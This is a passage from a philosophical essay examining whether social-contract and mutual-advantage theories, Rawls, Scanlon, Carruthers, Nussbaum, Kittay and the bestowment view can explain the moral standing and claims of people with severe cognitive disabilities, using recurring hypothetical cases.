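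- If the collection excludes the unable member, she still receives 4 a round on average. She now pays in only eight rounds out of ten, because nobody pays when the unable member is sick, so she gains 3.2 a round.
- If there is no collection, she gains 0.

The unable member receives nine payments, worth 45, when he is sick. He therefore gains 4.5 a round if the others include him and nothing otherwise.

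Vanderschraaf is right that including him is mutually advantageous for the able members compared with having no scheme, since 3.1 is far better than 0. The scheme is also stable if the members treat him as always in good standing. An able member who refuses to pay for him saves 1, but if there is another round, she has a one in ten chance of being sick and losing 40, an expected loss of 4. She therefore does better to pay if the chance of another round is more than one in four. The scheme could also cover more people like him. Each one costs every able member 0.1 a round, and three able members would still gain slightly from a scheme that covered seven unable ones.

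Eriksson replies that the able members can do better still. Vanderschraaf compares sharing with all inactive people to sharing with none of them, but a third possibility is to share with everyone except those known to be permanently inactive, which gives each able member 3.2 in the example. She accepts that the threshold of 0.2929 is interesting, but it concerns what someone who is inactive part of the time wants. The vulnerability objection is about whether others would want to share with people who are inactive nearly all the time.

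The punishments do not help to choose between the two schemes. If the members agreed to punish anyone who failed to pay for the unable member, each would have a reason to pay, but they could equally agree to punish only those who failed to pay for one another. Eriksson observes that with the right punishments self-interested people will keep up almost any behaviour, so Vanderschraaf still has to explain why they would adopt a punishment that costs each of them 0.1 a round.

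If the group includes the unable member, the nine able members together lose 0.9 a round and he gains 4.5. An impartial person would think this well worth doing, but a self-interested able member has no reason to count the unable member's gain.

The able members would include him if they could not tell who was permanently unable, because they would then have to choose between covering everyone and having no scheme. They would also include him if finding out took more than 0.1 a round from each of them. Eriksson thinks it is usually easy to tell in practice. But she suggests that among our distant ancestors, keeping track of who would recover may have taken more resources than it saved, which may explain why most of us feel that we should share with everyone. If so, mutual advantage explains the origin of the feeling without giving anyone a reason to act on it now that doctors can tell who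 will recover.

Vanderschraaf could answer that he claims only that self-interested people can agree to share with everyone, not that they will. Eriksson finds this unsatisfactory, because self-interested people would not drop the Contribution Requirement, so a theorist who drops it does so on moral grounds. Vanderschraaf criticised Gauthier for importing a different theory of justice by building Locke's property rights into the starting point of the bargain. Eriksson thinks Vanderschraaf has done much the same with the rule that people need contribute only if they can.

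In *The silver bullet* (2022), the philosopher Jeppe von Platz argues that the game does not answer the objection. The game shows that people who seek mutual advantage can be concerned for the vulnerable in some situations, but critics hold that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every situation where it applies.

Van Schoelandt separates three complaints that critics tend to combine. The first is that a mutual-advantage society cannot protect the vulnerable, and a single example such as Vanderschraaf's game refutes it. The second is that nothing guarantees such a society will protect them. Van Schoelandt accepts this, and says defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. The third is that protection is improbable, and he thinks this calls for research into the conditions that make it more or less likely. In the example above, including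 the unable member is possible, but self-interest gives the others a small, steady reason to leave him out.

Whether a guarantee is too much to ask depends on what it would cover. The religious accounts, and the view that people have worth because of their human nature, at least imply that starving the disabled man would be wrong whatever others agreed to. Mutual-advantage theorists cannot guarantee even this, since on their view excluding him is unjust only if his society's rules already include him.

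Even if the agreement covers a disabled man, its members may owe him nothing. Van Schoelandt notes that critics might still object if a society gave benefits to vulnerable people only because it owed this to the others. A member who refuses to pay when the disabled man is sick breaks an agreement with the other able members, so on this theory she wrongs them. He is like Langton's chihuahua, which the neighbours treat well for its owner's sake.

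Sugden is not persuaded that the revised scheme is mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid spreading from agreements between pairs of people, like Hume's two farmers, and points out that nobody would make such an agreement with a person who could never return the help. He thinks people who cannot contribute could be included in other ways. Once members are used to the rule that everyone who is not sick should contribute, they could easily add "if they can." Or they may see that it would be inhumane to deny vital insurance to people who cannot pay for it through no fault of their own. Everyone then follows the new rule out of self-interest and comes to feel that breaking it is wrong. Sugden sees no need to ask whether it is also a rule of justice.

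He is probably right about how many real schemes came to include people who could not pay. But his explanation relies on the members' humanity, not their self-interest, both to move them from 3.2 to 3.1 and to keep them there whenever somebody proposes going back. Eriksson's Swedish article reports that many people find it deeply unjust that others should depend on changeable goodwill to live. This dependence is most dangerous for the man whom nobody visits, because people feel little sympathy for someone they never see.

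### Insurance, trust and other contributions

Some theorists think self-interested people would want to protect everyone if they took a broader view of what they stood to gain. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that they would set up a social insurance scheme, because anyone may have an accident or develop a serious illness. This argument works well for someone who becomes disabled later in life, and it also covers a retired worker who paid in for forty years. Van Schoelandt notes that one benefit of justice is that people keep their contracts, so justice must require insurers to pay out.

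People who have been disabled since birth are harder to insure, because insurance covers losses that might happen and theirs already has. Self-interested people who know they are healthy would not choose to pay the same premiums as people who certainly need care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that an insurance scheme works only if everyone agrees to equal premiums without knowing their own condition, and that it is hard to see how a mutual-advantage theorist could justify this requirement. Contractors might insist on protecting relatives they love, but that would not help a disabled man who has no relatives.

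Becker also argues that a society gains by helping disabled people to contribute, for instance by paying for rehabilitation. Installing a lift for a skilled worker who uses a wheelchair would clearly pay for itself. But Eriksson points out that self-interested people would pay for lifts or rehabilitation only where the extra contributions were worth more than the cost. Examples of disabled people with exceptional talents are limited in the same way. The physicist Stephen Hawking was severely disabled and contributed a great deal, but the disabled woman and man in our cases cannot do anything comparable.

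Anita Silvers and Leslie Pickering Francis (2005) propose a more radical change, which is to treat the social contract as a way of building trust rather than as a bargain. In *Justice through Trust*, they argue that theorists have pictured it as a bargain because of a nineteenth-century legal idea that each party to a contract must get something from the other. Under an older understanding, people could bind themselves for other good reasons, including concern for someone else. Silvers and Francis borrow the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which to trust people is to let them have power over something you care about, confident that they will not use it to do harm. Baier traces the handshake to people who put their weapon hands in each other's control.

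Many people who cannot bargain can still trust, including small children, and so can dogs. Silvers and Francis say that Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has a severe cognitive disability, clearly trusts people and withdraws her trust when they do not deserve it. They expect only people who cannot respond to others at all, such as those in a deep coma, to be incapable of trust. The disabled woman could therefore take part in this kind of contract, and so could the disabled man if he trusts the staff who look after him.

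Silvers and Francis argue that everyone benefits from this kind of trust. People often help others without expecting anything back from them, because they expect to be better off living among helpful people. Silvers and Francis cite research showing that people contribute to public goods when they believe others are cooperating, but hold back when they think others are taking advantage of them, even if holding back leaves them worse off. One of the best ways to learn whether people keep their commitments is to see how they treat someone who can neither reward nor punish them. On this view, a neighbour who sees the staff look after the disabled man properly has some reason to think he could rely on them too.

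Silvers and Francis also describe how unfair treatment destroys trust. Governments and charities once sent blind people to sheltered workshops to make brooms for much less than ordinary wages. Jacobus tenBroek, who founded the National Federation of the Blind in the United States, argued that the workshops weakened trust in the nation's commitment to democracy.

Eriksson doubts that the trust disabled people give to others is worth what their care costs. Other people can be trusting too, and disabled people differ in how trusting they are, as everyone does. This criticism does not affect the argument that caring for helpless people gives everyone evidence of how trustworthy their society is. In the made-up example, the others would gain by including the unable member if the extra trust were worth more than 0.1 a round to each of them.

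It may well be worth that much in ordinary times. But the value of the evidence depends on people seeing it, and few people see how the staff treat a man without visitors. A society could earn much the same reputation by looking after the disabled woman, whose family would complain if it did not, while quietly neglecting him. In a famine, feeding him could also cost far more than the extra trust was worth.

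Silvers and Francis would not want the disabled man's claim to depend on this calculation, because they do not think the parties to the contract are purely selfish. They think people who learn to trust one another come to care about one another's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that their view depends on the psychological claim that people who have learned to cooperate lose the disposition to cheat. Critics had already questioned a similar assumption in Gauthier's theory. If people do lose that disposition, Silvers and Francis have a good reason to include the disabled man, but the reason is people's concern for others and no longer mutual advantage.

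Another suggestion is that vulnerable people contribute by giving love to those who look after them. Eriksson finds this unattractive, because a person's food would depend on being lovable, or on having carers whom anyone could love. It would also give carers a dangerous power, since someone whose survival depends on making them feel loved cannot easily object if they abuse her.

The remaining proposal is to define contribution so that nearly everyone makes one. Andrea Sangiovanni argues that citizens support the state partly by obeying its laws, and one could say that even the most disabled person does this. The philosophers Marcus Sisson and DeNicolo count leaving other people in peace as a contribution. The disabled man meets both conditions. But self-interested people would give him benefits for keeping the peace only if he could do much damage by breaking it, and he cannot. If they agreed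 to leave him in peace in return, they would not be allowed to attack or rob him, but they would have no duty to feed him.

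## Agreement among equals who owe each other reasons

Mutual-advantage theorists cannot call it unjust when bargainers leave the disabled man out of their agreement. Other social-contract theorists think it is a mistake to treat justice as a bargain. They assume that people are moral equals, whatever each can offer or threaten, and ask which rules such equals could justify to one another. The best-known versions of this approach, called contractualism, are Rawls's theory of a just society and Scanlon's theory of right and wrong.

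Contractualism easily protects the paralysed woman who will never earn enough to pay her nurses. She can weigh reasons as well as anyone, so others must be able to justify their rules to her. The two disabled adults in our cases may never be able to follow a justification, and contractualists disagree about how to include them.

### Rawls's original position

Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, illustrates Rawls's objection to bargaining with an example. Marty and Mary will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Marty is desperate for money and Mary hardly cares, so she can hold out for $75. Both gain by agreeing, but Mary gets more only because Marty needs the money more. Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice".

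He therefore imagined a fairer starting point, which he called the original position. Each party in it represents a citizen, and the parties must choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their citizens' class, race, sex, talents or aims in life. Each party tries to do the best for her citizen, but since that citizen could be anyone, she has to consider how the principles would affect people in every position. If Marty and Mary had such representatives, neither representative would know which of the two was desperate, so neither would have a reason to accept less than half.

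Rawls argued that the parties would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. For income and wealth they would choose the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. In a made-up example, a society has three possible economies, which would give its three classes 10 each, or 15, 20 and 40, or 12, 40 and 70. The parties would choose the second economy because its poorest class gets the most, even though the third is richer overall.

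Citizens have a claim to this fair treatment because they have what Rawls later called the two moral powers, the capacities that make up moral personality. Strength and talent do not matter, because the parties do not know who has them. A gifted surgeon cannot refuse to cooperate with less gifted people on the ground that she would do better without them.

### The assumption of full cooperation

The parties do know that the citizens they represent are all, as Rawls assumed, "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he put aside permanent disabilities so severe that they prevent people from cooperating in the usual sense. The phrase "over a complete life" covers the infant, who will probably work one day, and the retired worker, who already has, but not the two disabled adults or the paralysed woman.

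Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, points out that this treats two different groups alike. The paralysed woman has both moral powers, so by Rawls's own standard others owe her a justification, yet nobody in the original position represents her. The disabled adults may lack the moral powers. Rawls thought it obvious that "we have a duty towards all human beings however severely handicapped", but he did not say whether this was a duty of justice. He accepted that if his theory could not be extended to such cases, it might have to give way to another theory.

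Rawls's assumption that everyone can cooperate in society is surprising, because he held that nobody deserves their natural talents and that a just society should not let those talents decide who prospers. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected that a severe disability is a perfect example of undeserved bad luck. Rawls said he made the assumption to postpone difficult questions about healthcare, but Stark thinks it also serves a more important purpose. The economist Kenneth Arrow had pointed out that the worst-off person might be someone whom very expensive treatment could keep barely alive. The difference principle would then require society to keep paying for small improvements in his life until everyone else was almost as badly off, regardless of who had produced the wealth. If the principle applies only among people who cooperate, it becomes a rule for sharing fairly what they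 have made together.

Eva Kittay, whose book *Love's Labor* (1999) drew attention to the assumption, did not think Rawls could correct it later as a detail. In a passage quoted in *Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* (DeVidi, Klausen and Lowry, 2023), she argues that the problem will remain as long as justice covers only "reciprocal relations among free and equal persons". Dependence is a normal part of human life, and dependent people need someone to look after them. The disabled woman's mother may have given up her job to feed and wash her daughter. If all the parties to the contract can look after themselves, none has a reason to ask what the mother will live on. The assumption therefore leaves out her claims too, although she is fully able to cooperate.

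### Repairs to Rawls's theory

In Rawls's theory, people choose principles of justice first, then write a constitution that respects them, and then pass laws. Stark proposes keeping the assumption of full cooperation in the original position but dropping it when people write the constitution. To protect themselves in case they turned out to be permanently unable to cooperate, they would guarantee everyone a social minimum that covers food, shelter, clothing, transport and similar needs. The difference principle would still govern how producers share what they produce, while people who cannot produce would have a separate claim based on need. Some framers of the constitution would turn out to represent people without the moral powers, and would act as their trustees.

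Under Stark's proposal, the disabled man has a constitutional right to food and shelter, which a parliament could not vote away. How much support he would get is less certain. Stark leaves healthcare aside, and the man's need for someone to feed and wash him falls somewhere between healthcare and the needs on her list. She also holds that taxes must not rise so far that the worst-off cooperating citizens lose by it. This limits how much the state may collect, but it does not settle how to divide the money between the disabled man and the lowest-paid workers. If legislators used the difference principle for that too, the workers would get everything, because the principle applies only to them.

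A deeper problem is why the framers should represent the man at all. Beaudry argues in *Disability and Contractual Expectations* that Stark's proposal allows for a principle of need without justifying it. Stark can justify the principle in the paralysed woman's case, since the woman must live under the rules and can ask for reasons. But Stark holds that nobody owes a justification to someone who could not understand one. She rightly adds that such a person may still have claims of justice, but the requirement to justify principles does not explain where those claims come from. The framers act as the man's trustees only if someone has already decided that he belongs.

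Stark's 2009 paper deals with a related difficulty. Rawls took from Hume the idea that questions of justice arise only between people of roughly equal powers. This seems to conflict with the claim that the moral powers are enough, since a person might have these powers and still be too weak for others to need her cooperation. Stark replies that Hume's condition plays no role in Rawls's theory, because the parties cannot know how strong anyone is. On her reading, every person has claims of justice, and reciprocity governs only how people share the results of cooperation. This answers the worry about the paralysed woman but does less for the disabled man, who may not be a person in Rawls's sense.

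How much depends on the moral powers is unclear. The philosopher Samuel Freeman notes that Rawls called them sufficient, but not necessary, for a claim to justice in *A Theory of Justice*. In *Political Liberalism*, however, Rawls made them "the necessary and sufficient condition" for counting as a full and equal member of society. Another of Rawls's defenders, Jonathan Quong, appeals instead to the natural duty to help people in distress. If citizens can fulfil this duty only by acting together, the state may tax them to make sure they do.

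Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, thinks such additions look ad hoc if reciprocity still limits the main principles to people who contribute. He prefers to change what reciprocity requires. An able person who refuses to do his share fails to treat others as his equals, but someone who cannot contribute disrespects nobody. Vanderschraaf drew the same distinction on the grounds that punishing people who cannot contribute would deter no one. Lister draws it because he sees fair sharing as part of a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals.

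This shows why the disabled man's inability should not count against him. But Lister says that a relationship of mutual recognition requires each person to recognise the other as an equal, and the man may never be able to do so. If fair sharing matters because it creates such relationships, it is hard to see how sharing fairly with him would create one. On Lister's view, he would still have a claim to be fed, because the duty to save someone from starving does not depend on whether that person would do the same.

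### Nussbaum's alternative

Martha Nussbaum thinks these difficulties are a reason to stop deriving justice from a contract. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires and makes that the minimum a society owes each of its members. Her list of ten capabilities includes being able to live a life of normal length, to move about freely, to use one's imagination, and to have attachments to other people and things. A government must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each capability. It may not make up for a shortage of one with a surplus of another, or sacrifice one person's capabilities to raise the average.

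Nussbaum holds that human dignity comes from our animal nature as well as from reason, so nobody has to be able to reason or contribute to have it. Under her theory, the disabled man is also owed more than Stark's social minimum. A care home that kept him clean and well fed but gave him no chance to form attachments would fail him, and better meals would not make up for it. However, some capabilities on her list, such as reflecting critically on one's own plan of life, may be out of his reach whatever others do. Nussbaum would have guardians exercise some capabilities for people like him, but, as Wasserman and McMahan object, this is not the same as his exercising them.

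*Respecting Human Dignity* (Stark 2009) defends the social contract against Nussbaum. Nussbaum accepts that the ability to reason is part of what gives people dignity, and Stark argues that respecting this ability requires political principles that can be justified to everyone who must obey them. Nussbaum tries to meet this requirement with Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people of different religions and philosophies support the same principles for their own reasons. Stark thinks this cannot replace the contract and is no better at including people with severe cognitive impairments. People too impaired to hold a religion or philosophy have no basis for joining such a consensus.

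Nussbaum does not need him to join the consensus, however. In her theory, he has the entitlements because of his dignity, and the consensus explains how a diverse society could keep honouring them. Stark's objection therefore concerns the citizens who pay for his care and may ask why they should. Nussbaum can tell them that her list fits our firmest intuitions about a life worthy of human dignity. That will persuade most people, but it gives no argument to someone like McMahan, who doubts the intuition that all human beings have the same dignity.

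### Scanlon's test

T. M. Scanlon uses the idea of agreement to explain what makes any act wrong, not only what makes a society just. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of general principles that "no one could reasonably reject". The people in his account know their own circumstances, with no veil of ignorance, and they consider everyone's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, Hobbes's bargainers want to justify themselves only so that others will do what suits them, whereas Scanlon's contractors value living with others on justifiable terms for its own sake.

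To test a principle, we compare the objections that individuals could make to it and to the alternatives. Suppose the paralysed woman's care costs £100,000 a year, and a million taxpayers pay ten pence each. Her objection to a principle that let them refuse is that she would die. Each taxpayer's objection to paying is the loss of ten pence. This is a weak objection, and the taxpayers may not add theirs together, because Scanlon allows people to object only on their own behalf. The total cost, which would decide the matter for a group of bargainers, therefore does not outweigh her claim.

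A person can reject a principle for reasons other than how well off it would leave her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares a rule that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. A person who loses equally under both can still reject the racist rule, because it fails to respect her. The paralysed woman could similarly reject a rule that put people who earn nothing at the end of every hospital queue. In a famine, her objection to starving would be as strong as anyone else's.

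All this assumes that the person can have reasons in Scanlon's sense. Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, explains that Scanlon limits "what we owe to each other" to beings with "judgment-sensitive attitudes", such as beliefs, intentions and many hopes and fears, for which it makes sense to ask someone's reasons. Scanlon thinks it makes no sense to justify oneself to a being without such attitudes. In his view, its pain is still bad, and causing that pain without good reason is wrong in a broad sense but does not wrong the being itself. He regards cruelty to most animals this way.

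Scanlon thinks more can be said for the disabled man, who would otherwise be in the same position. Infants will normally come to have judgement-sensitive attitudes, so they are not a separate kind of creature from adults. People who will never have these attitudes were still born to human beings, and he considers this a strong reason to give them the same standing. We do so by imagining a trustee who rejects principles on their behalf, as they could if they were able to reason.

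### Why birth should count

Scanlon denies that relying on birth is speciesism. Elmore takes him to mean that people born to human beings would normally develop the ability to reason. On that reading, Scanlon's argument has the weakness that McMahan and Lloyd found in other appeals to what is typical of a species, because it judges a man who cannot reason by an ability he does not have. Birth might matter instead because it makes him one of us, the child of people like ourselves. That would give human beings a reason to include him, though McMahan's Martians would not share that reason.

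On either reading, birth protects the man better than affection would, because he was born to human beings and that remains true when his parents are dead and nobody visits him. He and the disabled woman have the same claim.

The philosopher Matthew Talbert objects that it is arbitrary to use trustees for human beings who cannot reason but refuse them to animals. He adds that Scanlon already uses something like a trustee for everyone, because most adults are careless or badly informed some of the time, and Scanlon's test depends on what they could reasonably reject if they thought carefully, not on what they actually reject. This makes it less of a step for a trustee to speak for the disabled man, but then it is no greater a step for one to speak for a dog. Scanlon allows that a contractualist could include animals this way, but thinks the result would hardly differ in practice from condemning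 cruelty in the broad sense.

Whether we owe the duty to the man is a separate question from why we include him. A court may appoint a guardian for a child because a statute requires it, but the guardian then presents the child's claim, not the legislature's. In the same way, the tie of birth only explains why the man has a trustee in Scanlon's account. The trustee would object that the man will go hungry, and anyone who starved him would wrong him.

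Scanlon's example of a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney to save you shows why this matters. The stranger is a person too, so such a friend does not respect you as a person and is good to you only because he happens to like you. A man whose standing depended on other people's fondness for their own kind would be no more secure. Scanlon therefore needs birth to be a good reason for including the man, whether or not people feel anything for him, but he says little about why it is one.

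### Contractors and the people they love

The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that contractors could have any reason to appoint trustees. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book on the moral standing of animals, he argues that nobody would want a representative for animals unless they already believed that animals deserve protection. But the contractors are not allowed to start with moral beliefs, because the contract is supposed to produce them. The same objection applies to a trustee for the disabled man. Scanlon and Stark can answer that a contract need not create morality from nothing and can help us work out what we owe to those who already count, but then something other than the contract must explain why the man counts.

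Carruthers thinks contractors with no moral beliefs would give rights directly only to rational agents, meaning those who can follow general rules and consider what would happen if everyone adopted them. He then looks for reasons they would extend the same rights to all human beings.

Carruthers thinks two possible reasons fail. The first is that every human being descends from rational agents, and Rawls suggested that the parties might represent family lines, to make them care about future generations. But in Scanlon's version people know their circumstances, and someone who will never have children could reject a rule that protects descendants. The second is that contractors might want protection in case they became senile. Carruthers replies that many people hope nobody will keep them alive in that state, and that a severely senile person may no longer be the person who made the agreement.

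Carruthers's main positive argument is that contractors want rules that ordinary people can live by, and people care about their children and ageing parents as deeply as they care about anything. If infants and senile people had no rights, others would have to respect only the feelings of their relatives, much as they respect someone's attachment to a car. Suppose a man is trapped in a mine because a parked Mercedes blocks the exit, and the owner will not return for five days. The man may destroy the car to get out, and the owner would have to accept compensation. No parent could accept compensation for a child killed in the same way. In *The Animals Issue*, a later essay with the same title as his book, Carruthers predicts that relatives would violently resist a rule that allowed this, and concludes that contractors would give standing to every human being. Christopher Morris, another philosopher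 in the contract tradition, has also argued that contractors would reject rules that left out the people they love.

This explains the standing of the disabled woman, whose family would certainly resist, but not that of the disabled man, for whom nobody would fight. On Carruthers's account, a rule that protected only people with living relatives who loved them would avoid the violence he predicts. Carruthers could reply that the resistance would come earlier, because parents of a disabled child often expect to die before she does and would never accept a rule that ended her rights when they died. This reply covers the man if his parents loved him, but it covers a foundling whom nobody has ever loved only if the rule also has to be simple.

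Carruthers's slippery-slope argument gives a reason to keep the rule simple. There is no sharp line between a slow learner and someone with a severe intellectual disability, or between a forgetful old man and a senile one. Contractors could give people rights in proportion to their ability to reason. But they would know that most people are "not very deeply theoretical", and that people who get used to denying rights to some human beings may go on to deny them to others they consider stupid or deviant. Including everyone is safer than proportional rights, for much the same reason that it is safer than an official test of reasoning. *Contractualism on animals*, a set of lecture notes for students, adds a worry like Kant's about cruelty to animals, that someone who learned to suppress natural sympathy for babies might become able to suppress it towards anybody.

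These arguments do cover the disabled man, since they do not depend on whether anyone loves him. Carruthers also thinks they establish more than the indirect reasons Kantians can give for protecting people who cannot reason. He compares his view with that of Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, who thinks we should treat young babies as if they had rights. For Carruthers, rights are what contractors would agree to, so babies and the disabled man really have them.

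Carruthers tests this with an astronaut called Astrid, who has left Earth for ever with her grandfather. As he grows senile, she gets bored and thinks of using him as a dartboard. Nobody else will ever know, yet this would plainly be very wrong, and Carruthers accepts that contractualism is "doomed" if it cannot explain why. He explains that contractors would give the grandfather the same right as everyone else, and Astrid would violate it. The nurse who kills the disabled man in secret would wrong him for the same reason.

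However, the contractors gave the grandfather this right only because of what would happen on Earth without it, and none of that can happen on the spaceship. The argument also depends on a prediction about human behaviour. Carruthers considers the objection that many societies have practised infanticide, and that some Inuit groups reportedly left old people to die in the snow, without becoming generally brutal. He answers that religious tradition kept these societies stable, and that they often lived close to starvation and withdrew support rather than killing. He compares them to a rescuer who lets go of a drowning person because the current is about to drown them both.

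That answer preserves the prediction but weakens the disabled man's protection. If it is permissible to withdraw support when it becomes too expensive, he may have a secure right not to be killed but no secure right to be fed. Most of what Carruthers says about all human beings concerns killing and cruelty, but the man would also die if the staff stopped coming.

### A status that depends on others

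Beaudry reviews many attempts to bring people with severe intellectual disabilities into the social contract, and concludes that they either fail or make these people's moral status "merely derivative or contingent". A status is derivative if it comes from someone else's claim, and contingent if it would disappear in different circumstances. He writes that people who are included because their relatives demand it are something like honorary guests.

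Carruthers denies that his account makes anyone a second-class citizen, because rational agents and other human beings end up with the same basic rights, though for different reasons. Similarly, a naturalised citizen's vote counts as much as anyone else's. But the comparison works only while the reasons hold. If people could reliably draw a line at severe disability and go no further, his slippery-slope argument would no longer give the disabled man any rights, while rational agents would keep theirs. Beaudry's criticism applies better to Carruthers than to Scanlon, because Scanlon relies on birth to human parents, which cannot change. However, Scanlon lacks a contractual reason for giving that fact so much weight.

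Beaudry makes the same complaint about the philosopher Adam Cureton, who suggests asking the parties to choose principles for a society that includes people with cognitive impairments. Every society includes them, but Beaudry doubts that this alone brings them within a contract. He thinks theorists who make such proposals already believe these people belong and then look for a contractual way to say so. He would keep the contract for relationships between people who can make agreements, and explain our duties to people with severe intellectual disabilities through ideals of care and trusteeship.

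DeVidi and colleagues ask what people with significant cognitive disabilities want when they claim "full citizenship". In 2016, Klausen interviewed eleven professionals in Ontario whose job is to help such people make their own choices. Nearly all refused to describe their work as helping people become more independent, because this wrongly implies that people without disabilities are independent. They spoke instead of relationships in which each person contributes something the others value, which need not be paid work.

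DeVidi and colleagues argue that a theory of justice should keep the requirement to contribute but count many more things as contributions. They think that Nussbaum, by dropping the requirement, treats disabled people mainly as recipients. They add that excusing people from contributing can shut them out, and they compare this with laws that once "protected" American women from public life. They quote Ruth Bader Ginsburg's remark that the pedestal had often turned out to be a cage.

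Philosophers who broaden what counts as contribution disagree about how far to go. Christie Hartley counts as a contributor anyone who can recognise others as living, responsive beings and communicate this to them, which leaves out very few people. The disabled woman does this when she responds to a familiar voice. On the stricter view of DeVidi and colleagues, a person contributes only if she does something because she knows that someone else values it. It is uncertain whether either disabled adult can do this.

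They meet this worry in two ways. First, others should presume that everyone can contribute with the right support, and in practice should hardly ever conclude that someone cannot, because people have so often underestimated those with disabilities. Second, a society must meet everyone's basic needs unconditionally. The presumption mainly requires society to pay for such things as alternative ways of communicating before saying that a person has nothing to offer. The duty to meet basic needs protects the disabled man whatever he can do, but their account of contribution does not explain this duty, which they take largely from Stark and from Lowry's earlier work.

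The interviews are modest evidence because Klausen spoke to the professionals and not to their clients, the clients had chosen the service, and DeVidi chairs the board of a charity that provides it. But they support the claim that many people with cognitive disabilities want to give as well as receive, which matters to how a care home treats its residents. The relationships that the professionals described as genuine were unpaid. The disabled man has no such relationships, so even if the staff met all his basic needs, he would still have nobody to give anything to.

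## Worth that comes from social bonds

Scanlon included people who cannot reason because they were born to human parents, which is a tie to other people and not an ability. Some philosophers think that human worth comes from ties like this. If they are right, a theory of human worth need not treat people who depend completely on others as exceptions. But the disabled man in our cases has fewer ties than anyone, so he is the hardest test for these accounts.

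### Some mother's child

Eva Kittay criticised Rawls for leaving dependence out of his theory, and she thinks philosophers in general go wrong by starting with independent adults. *Kittay's critique of Rawls*, a University of Waterloo course text, quotes her remark that "the independent individual is always a fictive creation" of men who could leave the work of care to others.

In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay describes an incident involving her daughter Sesha, then 32, who cannot speak or wash herself. Staff at her group home were wheeling her back from the bathroom, covered only by a towel, along a corridor where male residents could see her. The agency's director thought this offended Sesha's dignity, and the staff soon turned an equipment room into a more private bedroom for her. Nobody knew whether Sesha minded. The director may have acted on the chance that she did, and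 Kittay accepts this explanation as long as Sesha might feel embarrassment. If she cannot feel it, either she had no dignity to protect or dignity depends on something other than the ability to choose.

Kittay thinks human worth depends on care. She rejects Nussbaum's list of capabilities as a basis for dignity because she believes any standard of human functioning will leave somebody out. Human beings look after the sick, the old and the disabled far more than other animals do. A carer puts someone else's needs before her own and often gets nothing back. Kittay regards this as a moral power as distinctively human as reason. She argues that a carer who devotes herself to someone passes her own worth on to that person.

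Kittay sums up the idea in the saying that we are all "some mother's child". People say this about an enemy or a homeless man when others seem to have forgotten that he is human. She uses "mother" to mean any woman or man who takes responsibility for a dependent person and treats that person's well-being as bound up with her or his own. Being a mother's child is a relationship, so examining the abilities of Kittay's daughter, Sesha, would never reveal this source of her worth.

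If a child's worth comes from the mother, someone may ask where the mother got hers. If she got it from her own mother, and so on back, the chain never reaches a source. Kittay avoids this by tying dignity to the capacity to give care as well as to receiving it. But then carers have worth of their own, while people who can never care for anyone get theirs from others. Beaudry made a similar complaint about contract theories that give disabled people a "derivative" status. Kittay can reply that everyone needs years of care before they can reason or care for others, so the worth of people who can do these things also depends on others.

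Care does not always express respect. Kittay (2011), in *The ethics of care*, admits that carers have power over the most intimate parts of a person's life. Their help can be oppressive, and it conflicts with dignity when the person has to beg for it. Staff who keep a disabled man clean but handle him like a piece of furniture would not be giving him the kind of care Kittay means.

### The bestowment view

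Vehmas and Curtis (2017), in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*, develop Kittay's idea into a more general theory. They accept that psychological capacities are enough for full moral status, and think most people with profound intellectual disabilities are persons for that reason. They argue that the few who may not be persons in this sense get their worth from their relations to the rest of the human community.

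Their first analogy, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also used, is the original painting that is worth more than a perfect copy. Vehmas and Curtis add that the original's extra value gives everyone, not only the artist's friends and admirers, a reason not to damage it. They conclude that a value can come from a particular relation and still give reasons to people outside it.

Vehmas and Curtis's other analogy is the treatment of the dead. A corpse has no thoughts, feelings or interests, yet most people believe we must treat it with whatever the local culture counts as respect. They think someone alone with a body on a desert island would still have this duty, so its purpose is not just to spare other people's feelings. Since nothing in the body itself explains the duty, Vehmas and Curtis trace it to the body's relation to the person who once lived.

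By analogy, a human being who lacks the capacities of a person can have a person's worth through what they call the human community relation. This relation holds when human parents have a child, human beings raise and care for the child, and the community treats the child as human. The child need never vote, work or pay taxes. They do not think biological descent is enough by itself, though Scanlon's tie of birth may suggest that it is.

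Neither analogy shows that people can wrong someone who has this kind of value. Vehmas and Curtis acknowledge that a work of art has no "sake" for which anyone could act, and someone who abuses a corpse may be wronging the person who died. But the disabled man can be comfortable or in pain, so other people can wrong him regardless of his relation to the human community. That relation only has to explain why his claims are as strong as everyone else's. This is easier than explaining the whole of a person's worth, as Wolterstorff tried to do with God's love.

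The explanation still has a gap, because parents' special duties to their own child do not give the child a stronger claim on strangers. Vehmas and Curtis agree, but argue that the human community relation must work differently because everyone owes people with profound disabilities the same care as any other human being. To defend this premise, they appeal to our firmest convictions, as they did in their argument modelled on Moore, and point out that McMahan does the same. He introduced his threshold of respect because he could not believe that a brilliant person is worth more than a dull one. This is a fair answer to McMahan, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that everyone owes this care.

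They also require some degree of consciousness. Nobody can take a table into the human community, because nothing one does to a table counts as kindness or cruelty. They conclude that babies born without most of the brain, if wholly unconscious, are worth less than most animals. This fits badly with their analogy, since a corpse is not conscious either but has value through a relation. Häyry (2016) reports in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* that Kittay includes these babies. Both disabled adults in our cases are conscious, so they meet the requirement.

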